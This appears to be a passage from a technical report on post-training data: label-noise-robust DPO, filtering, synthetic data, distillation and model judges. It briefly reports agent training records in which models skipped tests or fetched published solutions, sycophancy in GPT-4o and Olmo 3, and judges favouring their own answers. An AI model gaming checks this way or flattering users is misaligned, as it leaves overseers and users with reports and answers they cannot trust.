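| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO corrects for a known error rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, where L is the usual loss on the recorded label and L′ is the loss with the label reversed:

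robust loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, this is 1.125 × L − 0.125 × L′. If 10% of labels are reversed, the errors cancel over many comparisons, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. The formula fails at 50%, when the labels contain no information. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%, which includes the 16% implied by 73% agreement. In the experiment, the correction recovered most of the performance lost to label errors at a 10% error rate, but only about a third at 30%. Conservative DPO, which trains partly towards the opposite label in case the recorded one is wrong, did worse than no correction.

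PLC-DPO and RW-DPO instead reduce or reverse the influence of individual labels that conflict with what the model has learned. Even with 30% of the labels reversed, both beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, although neither identified most of the reversed labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than expected by chance. RW-DPO was more accurate, but it detected only about 30% of the reversed labels and also flagged 11–13% of the others. Both methods also helped when no labels had been reversed, so they may work largely by keeping the model from fitting any single label too closely, or by reducing the effect of errors already in the original labels. The experiment used one small model and a reward model as judge, so the exact figures may not apply in other settings.

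There is also a limit to what any such method can find. When two answers are close, honest annotators often choose the slightly worse one, so a reversed label looks normal. Luo and colleagues prove that with one label per comparison, and even odds that it is reversed, the best possible test is wrong 27% of the time at a score gap of one and 5% of the time at a gap of three. No formula can do better with a single label, but collecting more labels on the same comparison can help.

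Errors that follow a pattern are even harder to handle. Luo and colleagues simulated label reversals linked to an irrelevant feature, similar to the way length could sway annotators, and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. The angle was about 34 degrees for ordinary DPO and 32 for RW-DPO, compared with 9 when the researchers corrected all the labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversal vary between comparisons, which could help if a developer knows which features cause the errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests reversals that favour shorter answers and reports that its method predicted test preferences better than other robust methods did. A developer who doesn't suspect a bias would still have trouble telling it from a real preference.

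### Filtering large collections

Developers can also delete doubtful labels before training. Skywork's researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million. They began with a small set that annotators had checked under the full protocol, trained a reward model, and looked for comparisons similar to those it got wrong. Language models labelled these after seeing related examples that people had checked. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. The process for the rest was automatic. In most cases, it kept a comparison if the reward model agreed with the label and otherwise used language models to decide.

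Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting reward model. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone gained 0.1 points, and adding human checking brought the total gain to 2.3. The researchers also reversed the labels on some discarded comparisons and added them back, which raised the best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. This is good evidence that many of the original labels were backwards.

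The automatic stage lets the same amount of human checking cover much more data, but it tends to keep labels that match the reward model's scores. If the model consistently misjudges some kinds of comparison, the filter can remove the examples that would have corrected it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that filtering out items on which annotators disagree can similarly exclude questions that are genuinely complex.

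### Failures at data vendors

A developer who buys data can't watch the vendor's checks, and vendors' controls have failed in several ways. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that they saw people using AI "all the time". 虎嗅 reports that developers have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disorder, and repeats claims that some vendors have experts put their names on synthetic data. These claims are industry talk, but checking the experts' CVs would not expose such a fraud. A leak of four terabytes of data from Mercor led to a class action and caused Meta to pause its work with the company. If a leak includes gold items or screening answers, they no longer work as tests.

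Some developers now test the data they buy from vendors directly, by training one model with it and another without it. This measures whether the data improves the model, which is what buyers care about most, but it requires extra training runs and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It can also miss harm that the developer's tests don't measure, as when OpenAI's tests did not detect the flattery in GPT-4o.

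## Prompts and answers written by models

A developer can have a model write training data instead of buying it. Training data is called synthetic if its prompts, answers or labels came from a model, though people may still have contributed a lot to it.

| What the model writes | Example | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A question that a lawyer's existing advice would answer | The advice |
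| The answer | A reply to a real tenant | The tenant's question |
| The reasoning | A count of the days, written out before the answer | The question and the correct date |
| The whole task | A mock letting agency, a request, and tests to check the result | Perhaps only a topic and some instructions |

Writing a prompt to fit an answer makes sense when good answers already exist. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes 1.2 million circuit-design examples built from designs in open-source repositories. Models wrote specifications to match the designs, or added realistic bugs to the designs so that the original became the correct answer.

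### Where the prompts come from

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, turns a small set of prompts into a large one:

1. People write or choose some seed prompts.
2. A program picks a few at random and shows them to a model.
3. The model writes a new prompt of the same kind.
4. The program discards prompts that closely resemble existing ones, adds the rest to the pool and starts again.
5. A model answers the prompts.

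*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason before it writes a prompt. For open-ended requests, the model lists what two seed prompts have in common, plans a similar prompt and then writes it. For questions with a definite answer, it also solves each question it writes. The researchers then have a model answer the question several more times, and they drop the question if the most common answer differs from the first solution. This removes many questions with wrong answers, along with some that are too hard. It can't remove questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time.

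Open-ended prompts have no answer to compare, so the researchers used a reward model to score replies. They generated 32 prompts from each pair of seeds, had a model write several replies to each, and kept the prompt whose worst reply scored highest. The idea is that a vague or impossible request tends to produce at least one bad reply.

A list of subjects can replace the seed prompts. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) built small models for 54 languages with little training data, such as Maori and Scottish Gaelic. For each language, a teacher model started from 16 broad subjects, listed 20 topics for each, and then ten narrower topics for each of those. It wrote three prompts on each of the 3,536 subjects and topics, or about 10,600 in all. Generating the data and training the model cost less than $50 per language.

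Many of the prompts were short or simple, so Devine and colleagues had the teacher make half of them longer or more complex. Evol-Instruct, a 2023 method, uses this kind of rewriting over several rounds, each time making a prompt harder or moving to a new subject. For example, a tenant might ask when a lease can end if they post their notice on 30 March. A harder version could add that the lease treats posted notice as delivered three days later, which moves the earliest end date from 31 May to 30 June. The old answer is then wrong, and conditions added over several rounds may contradict one another, so a rewritten prompt needs a new answer and a new check.

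Magpie (2024) generates prompts without seed examples or specified subjects. A chat model's training data marks where each user turn begins. When a developer gives the model only that marker, it writes a plausible user message and then answers it. This costs very little, but the prompts reflect the requests the model saw in training.

A model can also write its own questions during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a small model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote a question and answered it several times. Answers that matched the most common one earned a reward. The question earned a reward if the answers were neither all the same nor all different, which steered the model away from questions that were too easy or too hard.

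Accuracy on a set of linear equations rose from 44% to 60%, but a control that rewarded only correct formatting reached 55%, so much of the gain may have come from presenting answers properly. The result for three-digit multiplication is more convincing, because accuracy rose from 79% to 95% while the control reached 83%. For programming problems, the model wrote five tests for each question instead of relying on a vote, because testing a program is usually easier than writing one, whereas checking a multiplication takes about as much work as doing it.

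### Keeping only the answers that pass

The simplest way to get answers is to have a stronger teacher model write one for each prompt. If a verifier is available, developers often sample several answers per prompt and train only on those that pass, a method called rejection sampling.

Suppose a model answers 60% of prompts correctly, and the verifier passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 570 right ones and 40 wrong ones pass, so about 93% of the remaining data is right. That share is much lower when the same verifier is used on harder prompts.

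| Model's accuracy | Right answers kept, per 1,000 | Wrong answers kept, per 1,000 | Share of kept answers that are right | Share if the verifier passes only 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 93% | 99% |
| 20% | 190 | 80 | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 48 | 95 | 33% | 83% |

When a model answers a prompt correctly only 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts even a small share of the wrong answers can end up accepting more wrong answers than right ones. Getting the verifier to reject more wrong answers therefore helps most on the prompts where the model is weakest.

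Filtering also shifts the data toward easier prompts. If a model gets half the prompts right 60% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the hard prompts supply only 19% of the surviving answers. Sampling more answers to hard prompts can correct this. For its science data, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write four solutions to each problem, or 16 for harder problems, and another model graded them. But if a model can't solve a problem, the verifier in the example would still accept at least one of 16 wrong answers 81% of the time, assuming the verifier's mistakes are independent.

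An answer can also pass a check for bad reasons. NVIDIA collected records of models fixing real software bugs and removed those that would teach bad habits, even if the fix worked. In some of the removed records, the model never ran the tests or kept undoing its own edits. In others, it used commands that could have fetched code from elsewhere, including the published solution.

Strict filtering can throw away useful data, though. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write command-line tasks with tests, then attempt the tasks. They trained a small student model on the attempts and tested it on 89 tasks that people had written and checked.

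| Attempts used for training | Number | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Only those the teacher completed | 104,603 | 6.7% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |

The researchers suggest that failed attempts show the student realistic errors and how to recover from them. That is plausible, but the unfiltered set was about three times as large as the filtered set, and they did not compare sets of equal size. A model also wrote the tests, so some of the attempts that failed may have been correct. The safest conclusion is that deleting two thirds of a dataset can harm the student more than keeping the errors in it.

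Filtering also wastes computation, since developers usually generate an entire answer before checking it. In *Know When To Fold 'Em*, Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026) checked answers at several points during generation and stopped when they found a mistake. In one example, the model calculated 3 × 60 when the problem required 4 × 60, and the usual method would have generated 875 tokens before rejecting the answer. Across seven sets of problems, early stopping used 11–77% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. The checks are simple rules about arithmetic, formatting and signs of invented facts, so they would probably miss a solution that has correct arithmetic but takes the wrong approach.

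### On-policy distillation

A student that learns only from a teacher's answers gets little practice in dealing with its own mistakes. If the teacher never makes the mistake of writing that a lease can end on 9 May, the student has no example of how to continue after making it. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) explains that one plausible but wrong token changes the context for everything that follows, and that training on ideal answers teaches the student little about how to continue from there.

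On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher gives the probability with which it would have chosen each of the student's tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a token as

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student has written "so the lease can end on" and continues with "9". If the student gives that token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 2%, the reward is ln(0.02 / 0.5) ≈ −3.2, and training makes "9" less likely at that point. If the student instead continues with "31", and the student's probability for it is 40% and the teacher's is 95%, the reward is about +0.9. The average reward over the student's answers is zero when the two models' probabilities match and negative otherwise.

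A pass/fail verifier gives one result for a whole answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives a separate signal for every token. NVIDIA therefore needed only one answer per prompt and found no benefit from more. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions that score the token the student model sampled, the few most likely tokens, or the entire vocabulary. Scoring the entire vocabulary takes the most computation but shows which alternatives have a high probability under the teacher model.

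The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's specialist teachers from versions of the model itself, in areas such as software, search and safety. The student answered prompts from every area, and the matching specialist scored its answers. NVIDIA then trained new specialists from the improved student and repeated the process.

The method can't separate good reasoning from familiar wording. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) points out that a teacher and student may give different probabilities because post-training has taught them different styles. If the teacher would have written "at the earliest" and the student writes "no sooner than", the student loses reward even though its phrase is correct. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, reports that distillation alone can shorten a student's answers by more than half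 without a reliable change in accuracy. Shorter answers are useful, but this result also means that a student can become much more like its teacher in length without solving more problems.

### Choosing a teacher

Developers often choose the largest or highest-scoring model they can get as the teacher, the model that writes the training data. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) tested this practice with ten teachers in six languages, training 240 student models on more than 1.4 million examples. Each teacher's score combines the quality of its data with its students' improvement in mathematics, chat and cultural knowledge. Five of the ten teachers show the pattern.

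| Teacher (size in billions of parameters) | Average score | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.726 | 1.655 | 0.145 |
| Aya Expanse (32) | 0.706 | 1.468 | −0.058 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.469 | 1.644 | −0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.140 | 1.195 | −0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | −0.356 | 0.891 | −1.693 |

Miranda and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its benchmark results significantly predicted how well it taught. The smallest Gemma model was a better teacher than a Llama model more than 17 times its size. But the study tested only ten teachers, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the larger models did better within both the Gemma and Llama families. Size seems to help when other things are equal, but differences between families can outweigh it.

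For three of the four student models tested, a teacher from the student's own family was among the best two. The exception was the Llama student, because Llama models were weak teachers for every student. Models in the same family probably split text into tokens in similar ways, which could make imitation easier.

A student model can also outperform its teacher. NVIDIA trained its reasoning specialist partly on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the specialist scored 92.5 on a set of olympiad mathematics questions, against 88.0 for DeepSeek's model. It scored lower than DeepSeek's model on a broad test of expert knowledge, 32.1 against 34.5. Filtering and reinforcement learning probably account for some of the specialist's success.

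### How much post-training data is synthetic

According to a figure cited by Devine and colleagues, models wrote 98% of the post-training data for Nemotron-4, which NVIDIA released in 2024. The model's pre-training text came mostly from people. Later open reports usually give the number of examples of each kind instead of one percentage.

*Olmo 3* describes the fine-tuning data for the model's reasoning version as synthetic examples with long reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for the version that answers directly. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so people wrote the prompts for at least 14% of the data. Only 69 examples are "hardcoded". *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the main set of comparisons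 needed no human labels, because either model size or GPT-4.1 determined which answer was preferred.

The Nemotron 3 Ultra report gives the number of examples for only some of its fine-tuning data. Those numbers, excluding circuit designs, add up to about 7.8 million examples, and models wrote the answers in all of them. Of these, DeepSeek models answered 3.7 million on mathematics, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 3.5 million on competitive programming.

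DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning answers sampled from an earlier version of the model and then filtered. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, from the same year, describes using models to invent tools, users and tasks for training agents. In these open recipes, a model writes nearly every answer that the new model is trained to imitate, while the prompts come from more varied sources.

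Closed developers disclose much less. Pi and colleagues write that the training data behind leading command-line agents remains "largely undisclosed". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template, issued in 2025, providers state whether they used synthetic data and which models generated it, but they don't have to state what share of their post-training data was synthetic.

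### Comparisons with data from people

Yu and colleagues trained a small model on their synthetic mathematics questions, and it did better than models trained on two curated collections, s1k and OpenMathReasoning. The comparison with OpenMathReasoning is fairer, because both sets had roughly 10,000 questions before filtering, while s1k had only 893. For chat, training on 5,000 synthetic prompts gave better results on two benchmarks than training on prompts from WildChat. The synthetic prompts were more complex and tended to produce longer answers, which judges often favour. The researchers reduced this advantage by accounting for length when choosing winning answers for training, but they may not have removed it.

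These experiments test who should write the questions. Models wrote all the answers, so the results don't show that a model's answer about a lease is better than a lawyer's. Meta compared model and human answers more directly and found that Llama 2's answers were often as good as those from Meta's annotators, but the comparison covered only 180 examples.

Miranda and colleagues also compared sources of prompts, and the best one varied by language. With the larger Gemma model as teacher, answering existing prompts worked best in Arabic (0.80, against 0.03 for having the teacher write new ones) but did much worse in Indonesian (0.05 against 1.19). Some of the existing prompts were synthetic, so this is an imperfect comparison of human-written and model-written prompts.

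Synthetic text is also less varied than human text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by 35 models with more than two million comments that people had left on YouTube before chatbots were common. Comments from a single model were repetitive and missed whole subjects that people discussed. Using up to about 15 models for each video, and assigning each one a different angle, came closer to the human comments but did not match their variety. In the main experiment, those angles came from the human comments, an advantage that a developer without such comments would not have.

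A set of 10,000 model-written questions about leases could be nearly as uniform as a set made from a template. Few of the questions might ask three things at once, as some tenants do, or ask whether a tenant can simply stop paying.

### What people still supply

People contribute to Nemotron 3 Ultra's data mainly before and after models write it. The chat prompts start from real users' messages. The programming problems come from contests, and the software bugs come from real projects. Data vendors supplied search questions that each take 50–100 searches to answer. Staff wrote strategies for simulated users, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. Answers to unsafe requests follow a response policy.

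People also check the automatic filters. NVIDIA translated its safety data into six languages, translated the results back into English, and removed the 10–15% that differed too much from the original. Staff then read the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to make sure the filter was removing bad translations. For *Kakugo*, native speakers corrected translated test questions in three languages and judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

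Pi and colleagues had their teacher model write tasks and tests but not solutions, because they considered correct solutions too difficult to produce without people to check them. A few hours of expert work on a problem, a policy or a test can affect thousands of synthetic examples, and so can a mistake in that work.

### The dispute over rivals' models

Distillation is ordinary practice when a developer owns the teacher model or has permission to use it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its model Claude without permission. Anthropic said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

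In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Their advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and says that the companies also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. It describes proxy services that hide where requests come from, and efforts to extract the models' reasoning as well as their answers. It claims that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

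There is stronger evidence for large-scale copying than for that last claim. Sixteen million exchanges is about twice the number of model-written answers counted above for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it could make a real difference to a model. But the total covers three companies and doesn't show how many of the exchanges were used for training, or how much they improved the results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has separately named seven laboratories, and that none of these disclosures measures how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the companies it names are its competitors.

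Part of Anthropic's argument is that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, because a student trained on a teacher's programming answers would see few examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests. However, the companies could add their own safeguards, so the risk depends on what they do after distillation.

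American developers also use Chinese models as teachers. NVIDIA's report names models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.AI. In this case the developers have permission, because these companies publish the models' weights under licences that allow others to use them. Such licences can still impose conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of NVIDIA's synthetic datasets must follow the terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because those models wrote the data. NVIDIA kept about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 records in a public search dataset after removing those whose sources were not cleared for commercial use.

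The rules against unauthorised copying will be difficult to enforce. A developer can close suspicious accounts. But a rival can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

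## Judgements made by models

A language model can also replace the person who compares or grades answers. Developers call the resulting labels AI feedback, and training on them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly rely on AI feedback. Cost is an obvious reason. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that having GPT-4o score the answers to Tülu 3's 271,000 preference prompts cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. In the earlier example, three people's judgements on a single lease comparison cost $25.

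### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) to make an assistant less harmful. The researchers began with a model trained on human feedback solely to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They prompted the model to criticise its own answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this several times with principles drawn at random, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

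In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them. Each choice followed one of 16 principles, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, while people supplied the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

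A short list of principles is much easier to understand than tens of thousands of labels, and a developer can change it without hiring people to relabel the data. In one experiment, a model trained too much began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. People still have to choose the principles, and the researchers admit that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way.

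Crowd workers judged the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI feedback. The researchers told the workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the people who labelled the older training data had simply chosen the less harmful answer. The researchers suspect that training on those older labels rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which could have helped human annotators too.

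### From a prompt to a label

To judge the two lease answers, a model could receive the tenant's question, a principle ("Choose the answer that is more accurate and useful to the tenant"), the two answers numbered 1 and 2, and the words "The better answer is". The label comes from the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token.

With answer A first, the model might give A a probability of 80%. The developer then swaps the answers and runs the model again, and A gets only 60%. The difference is position bias, here a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two results gives 70%, and the reward model trains on that figure:

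loss = −0.7 × log P(A preferred) − 0.3 × log P(B preferred)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 above B. If the label recorded only "A wins", training would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. The target gap between the scores was then at most about 0.4, even when the judge was confident.

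Some judges give a verdict instead of a probability. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, accept a winner if it wins in both orders, or wins in one and ties in the other. If the two verdicts contradict each other, they record a tie. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, have each pair judged once, with the answers in a random order. This takes half as many calls as judging both orders and prevents position bias from consistently favouring one kind of answer, but the bias can still make individual labels wrong.

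Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a bias towards length or formatting, because those features move with the answer. Liu and colleagues report results from RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. One reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the right answer 92.1% of the time when style favoured it, but only 54.0% when it favoured the wrong one. For Skywork's main model, the figures were 97.0% and 86.5%, so better training data can reduce this bias considerably.

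Model judges can also grade answers against written criteria. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, had GPT-4o grade replies to people in crisis on five yes/no criteria, such as whether the reply checked for a risk of suicide. The judge's prompt included examples of psychologists' reasoning. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at about 0.45, compared with 0.1–0.2 for earlier prompts. This still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, which is too little to rely on for people at risk of suicide.

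### Pairs formed without a judge

Developers can also create comparisons without judging either answer. Olmo 3's developers did this by ranking a larger model's answers above a smaller model's. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, because the model being trained learns from the difference (delta) between two answers, even if both are worse than its own.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Small Qwen 2.5 models wrote the answers.

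| Comparisons used for further training | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B beats Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B beats Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B answers, with GPT-4o choosing the winner | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original comparisons | 63.0 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Using its judgements made no clear difference to the average, and neither did using the much stronger models that wrote Tülu 3's original answers.

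A simpler experiment in the same paper helps to explain why. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it on comparisons in which answers with three headings were preferred to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Comparisons teach a model which way to change, and training can push it far beyond either example. Weak answers can therefore improve a stronger model, but training can also exaggerate an accidental difference between the two sources. This may be why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs of this kind.

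The size rule doesn't always work. Performance stopped improving once the average gap in quality between the two answers reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Preferring answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model to those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made the student worse. The researchers suspect that training lowered the probability of both answers, and that this was harmful because both were much better than the student's own.

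### The case for replacing people

The usual argument for model judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Developers use agreement to assess human annotators, so a model that agrees as often should be able to do the same job. GPT-4.1 met that standard on HealthBench, where it matched physicians' grades slightly better than other physicians did.

However, equal agreement overall can hide poor judgement on difficult items. Suppose 80% of comparisons are easy and 20% are hard.

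| Who is compared | Agreement on easy items | Agreement on hard items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 93% | 70% | 88.4% |
| A model and a person | 98% | 50% | 88.4% |

The model makes fewer errors on easy comparisons, but on hard ones it agrees with people no more often than chance. Developers should therefore measure agreement separately on the items that most need good judgement.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could pass as one member of a group. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. For film ratings, average alpha stayed at 0.199 and the model passed a statistical test of equivalence. For the truthfulness of political statements, alpha barely moved, from 0.098 to 0.100, but the model failed the test because the results varied too much to rule out a meaningful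 difference.

Both results are weak evidence of the quality of the model's judgement, because the human raters hardly agreed with each other. Replacing one of the 43 people who rated political statements with random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090. The model also hadn't watched any of the films, so it could only draw on what people had written about them.

The second premise, that agreement with people is what matters, fails when those people share a mistake or bias, because a judge that repeats it will still score well.

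When a question has a known answer, researchers can test model judges against it. Chen and colleagues asked 11 models to judge pairs of answers, exactly one of which was correct, in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging the answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, another test with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.8% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% at low effort and 86.2% at high effort.

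These results support the argument that a strong model can be a better judge than a non-expert on technical tasks. Someone who can't program has little chance of spotting a subtle bug. Current models are considerably stronger than those in either study, which strengthens the case. The results don't transfer to matters of taste, where there is no correct answer.

### Errors that repeat

A model judge's mistakes are harder to average out than people's because they are more consistent. If 15 people divide 1,000 lease comparisons equally and one of them forgets the month-end rule, about 67 labels are at risk. If a single model judges all 1,000 and misapplies the rule, it can get every comparison that depends on the rule wrong, and running it again is unlikely to help. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts "high-noise, low-bias"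 human feedback with "low-noise, high-bias" AI feedback, but this understates human bias, since people also share biases.

Using several models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on three datasets. In two of them, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

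| Dataset | Best single model | Majority of nine models | Expected majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96% |

Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6. The corresponding figures for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. Weighting the models with the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected results.

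On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label for 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. The panel gives much less assurance than nine independent opinions would. It can still protect against choosing a bad model, because a developer without the human labels wouldn't know which one was best.

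The same problem appears in rubric grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the overlap in errors remained with each vendor's more powerful version. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence. Possible reasons include reading criteria too literally and a tendency to avoid top marks, but disagreement among the human raters may also have contributed.

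Shared errors can also distort scores in a particular direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models' own answers as the answer key for judging other models. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake, and underrated more accurate models by marking their correct answers wrong. The overrating was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

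### Judges that favour related models

Model judges often prefer their own answers. This may be bias, or their answers may be better. Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by using problems with known solutions. When the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answer in mathematics, it was the correct one about 95–97% of the time. But when Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it still preferred its own 86% of the time.

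Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its own answer is the correct one in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 931 of them (98%). In the other 50 pairs, it wrongly chooses its own answer 43 times. About 96% of its choices in its own favour are then correct, although it misses most of its own mistakes. The same misunderstanding can produce both the wrong answer and the wrong verdict. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem.

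Open-ended answers have no solution to check against, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference by comparing each judge with three other models. It found that the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data both affected the bias. This method can miss any preference that the judge shares with those models.

A judge may also favour a student model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, and used the same three models to judge the students. Their leakage score compares how often a judge chooses its own student with how often another judge chooses that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

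| How the judge was related to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between answers, for DPO | 5.2% |

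These figures come from one student model and the pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini. Across both students in the main experiment, every large score came from a pair that included Gemini. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage (−0.1% and 1.7%), so the effect is not universal.

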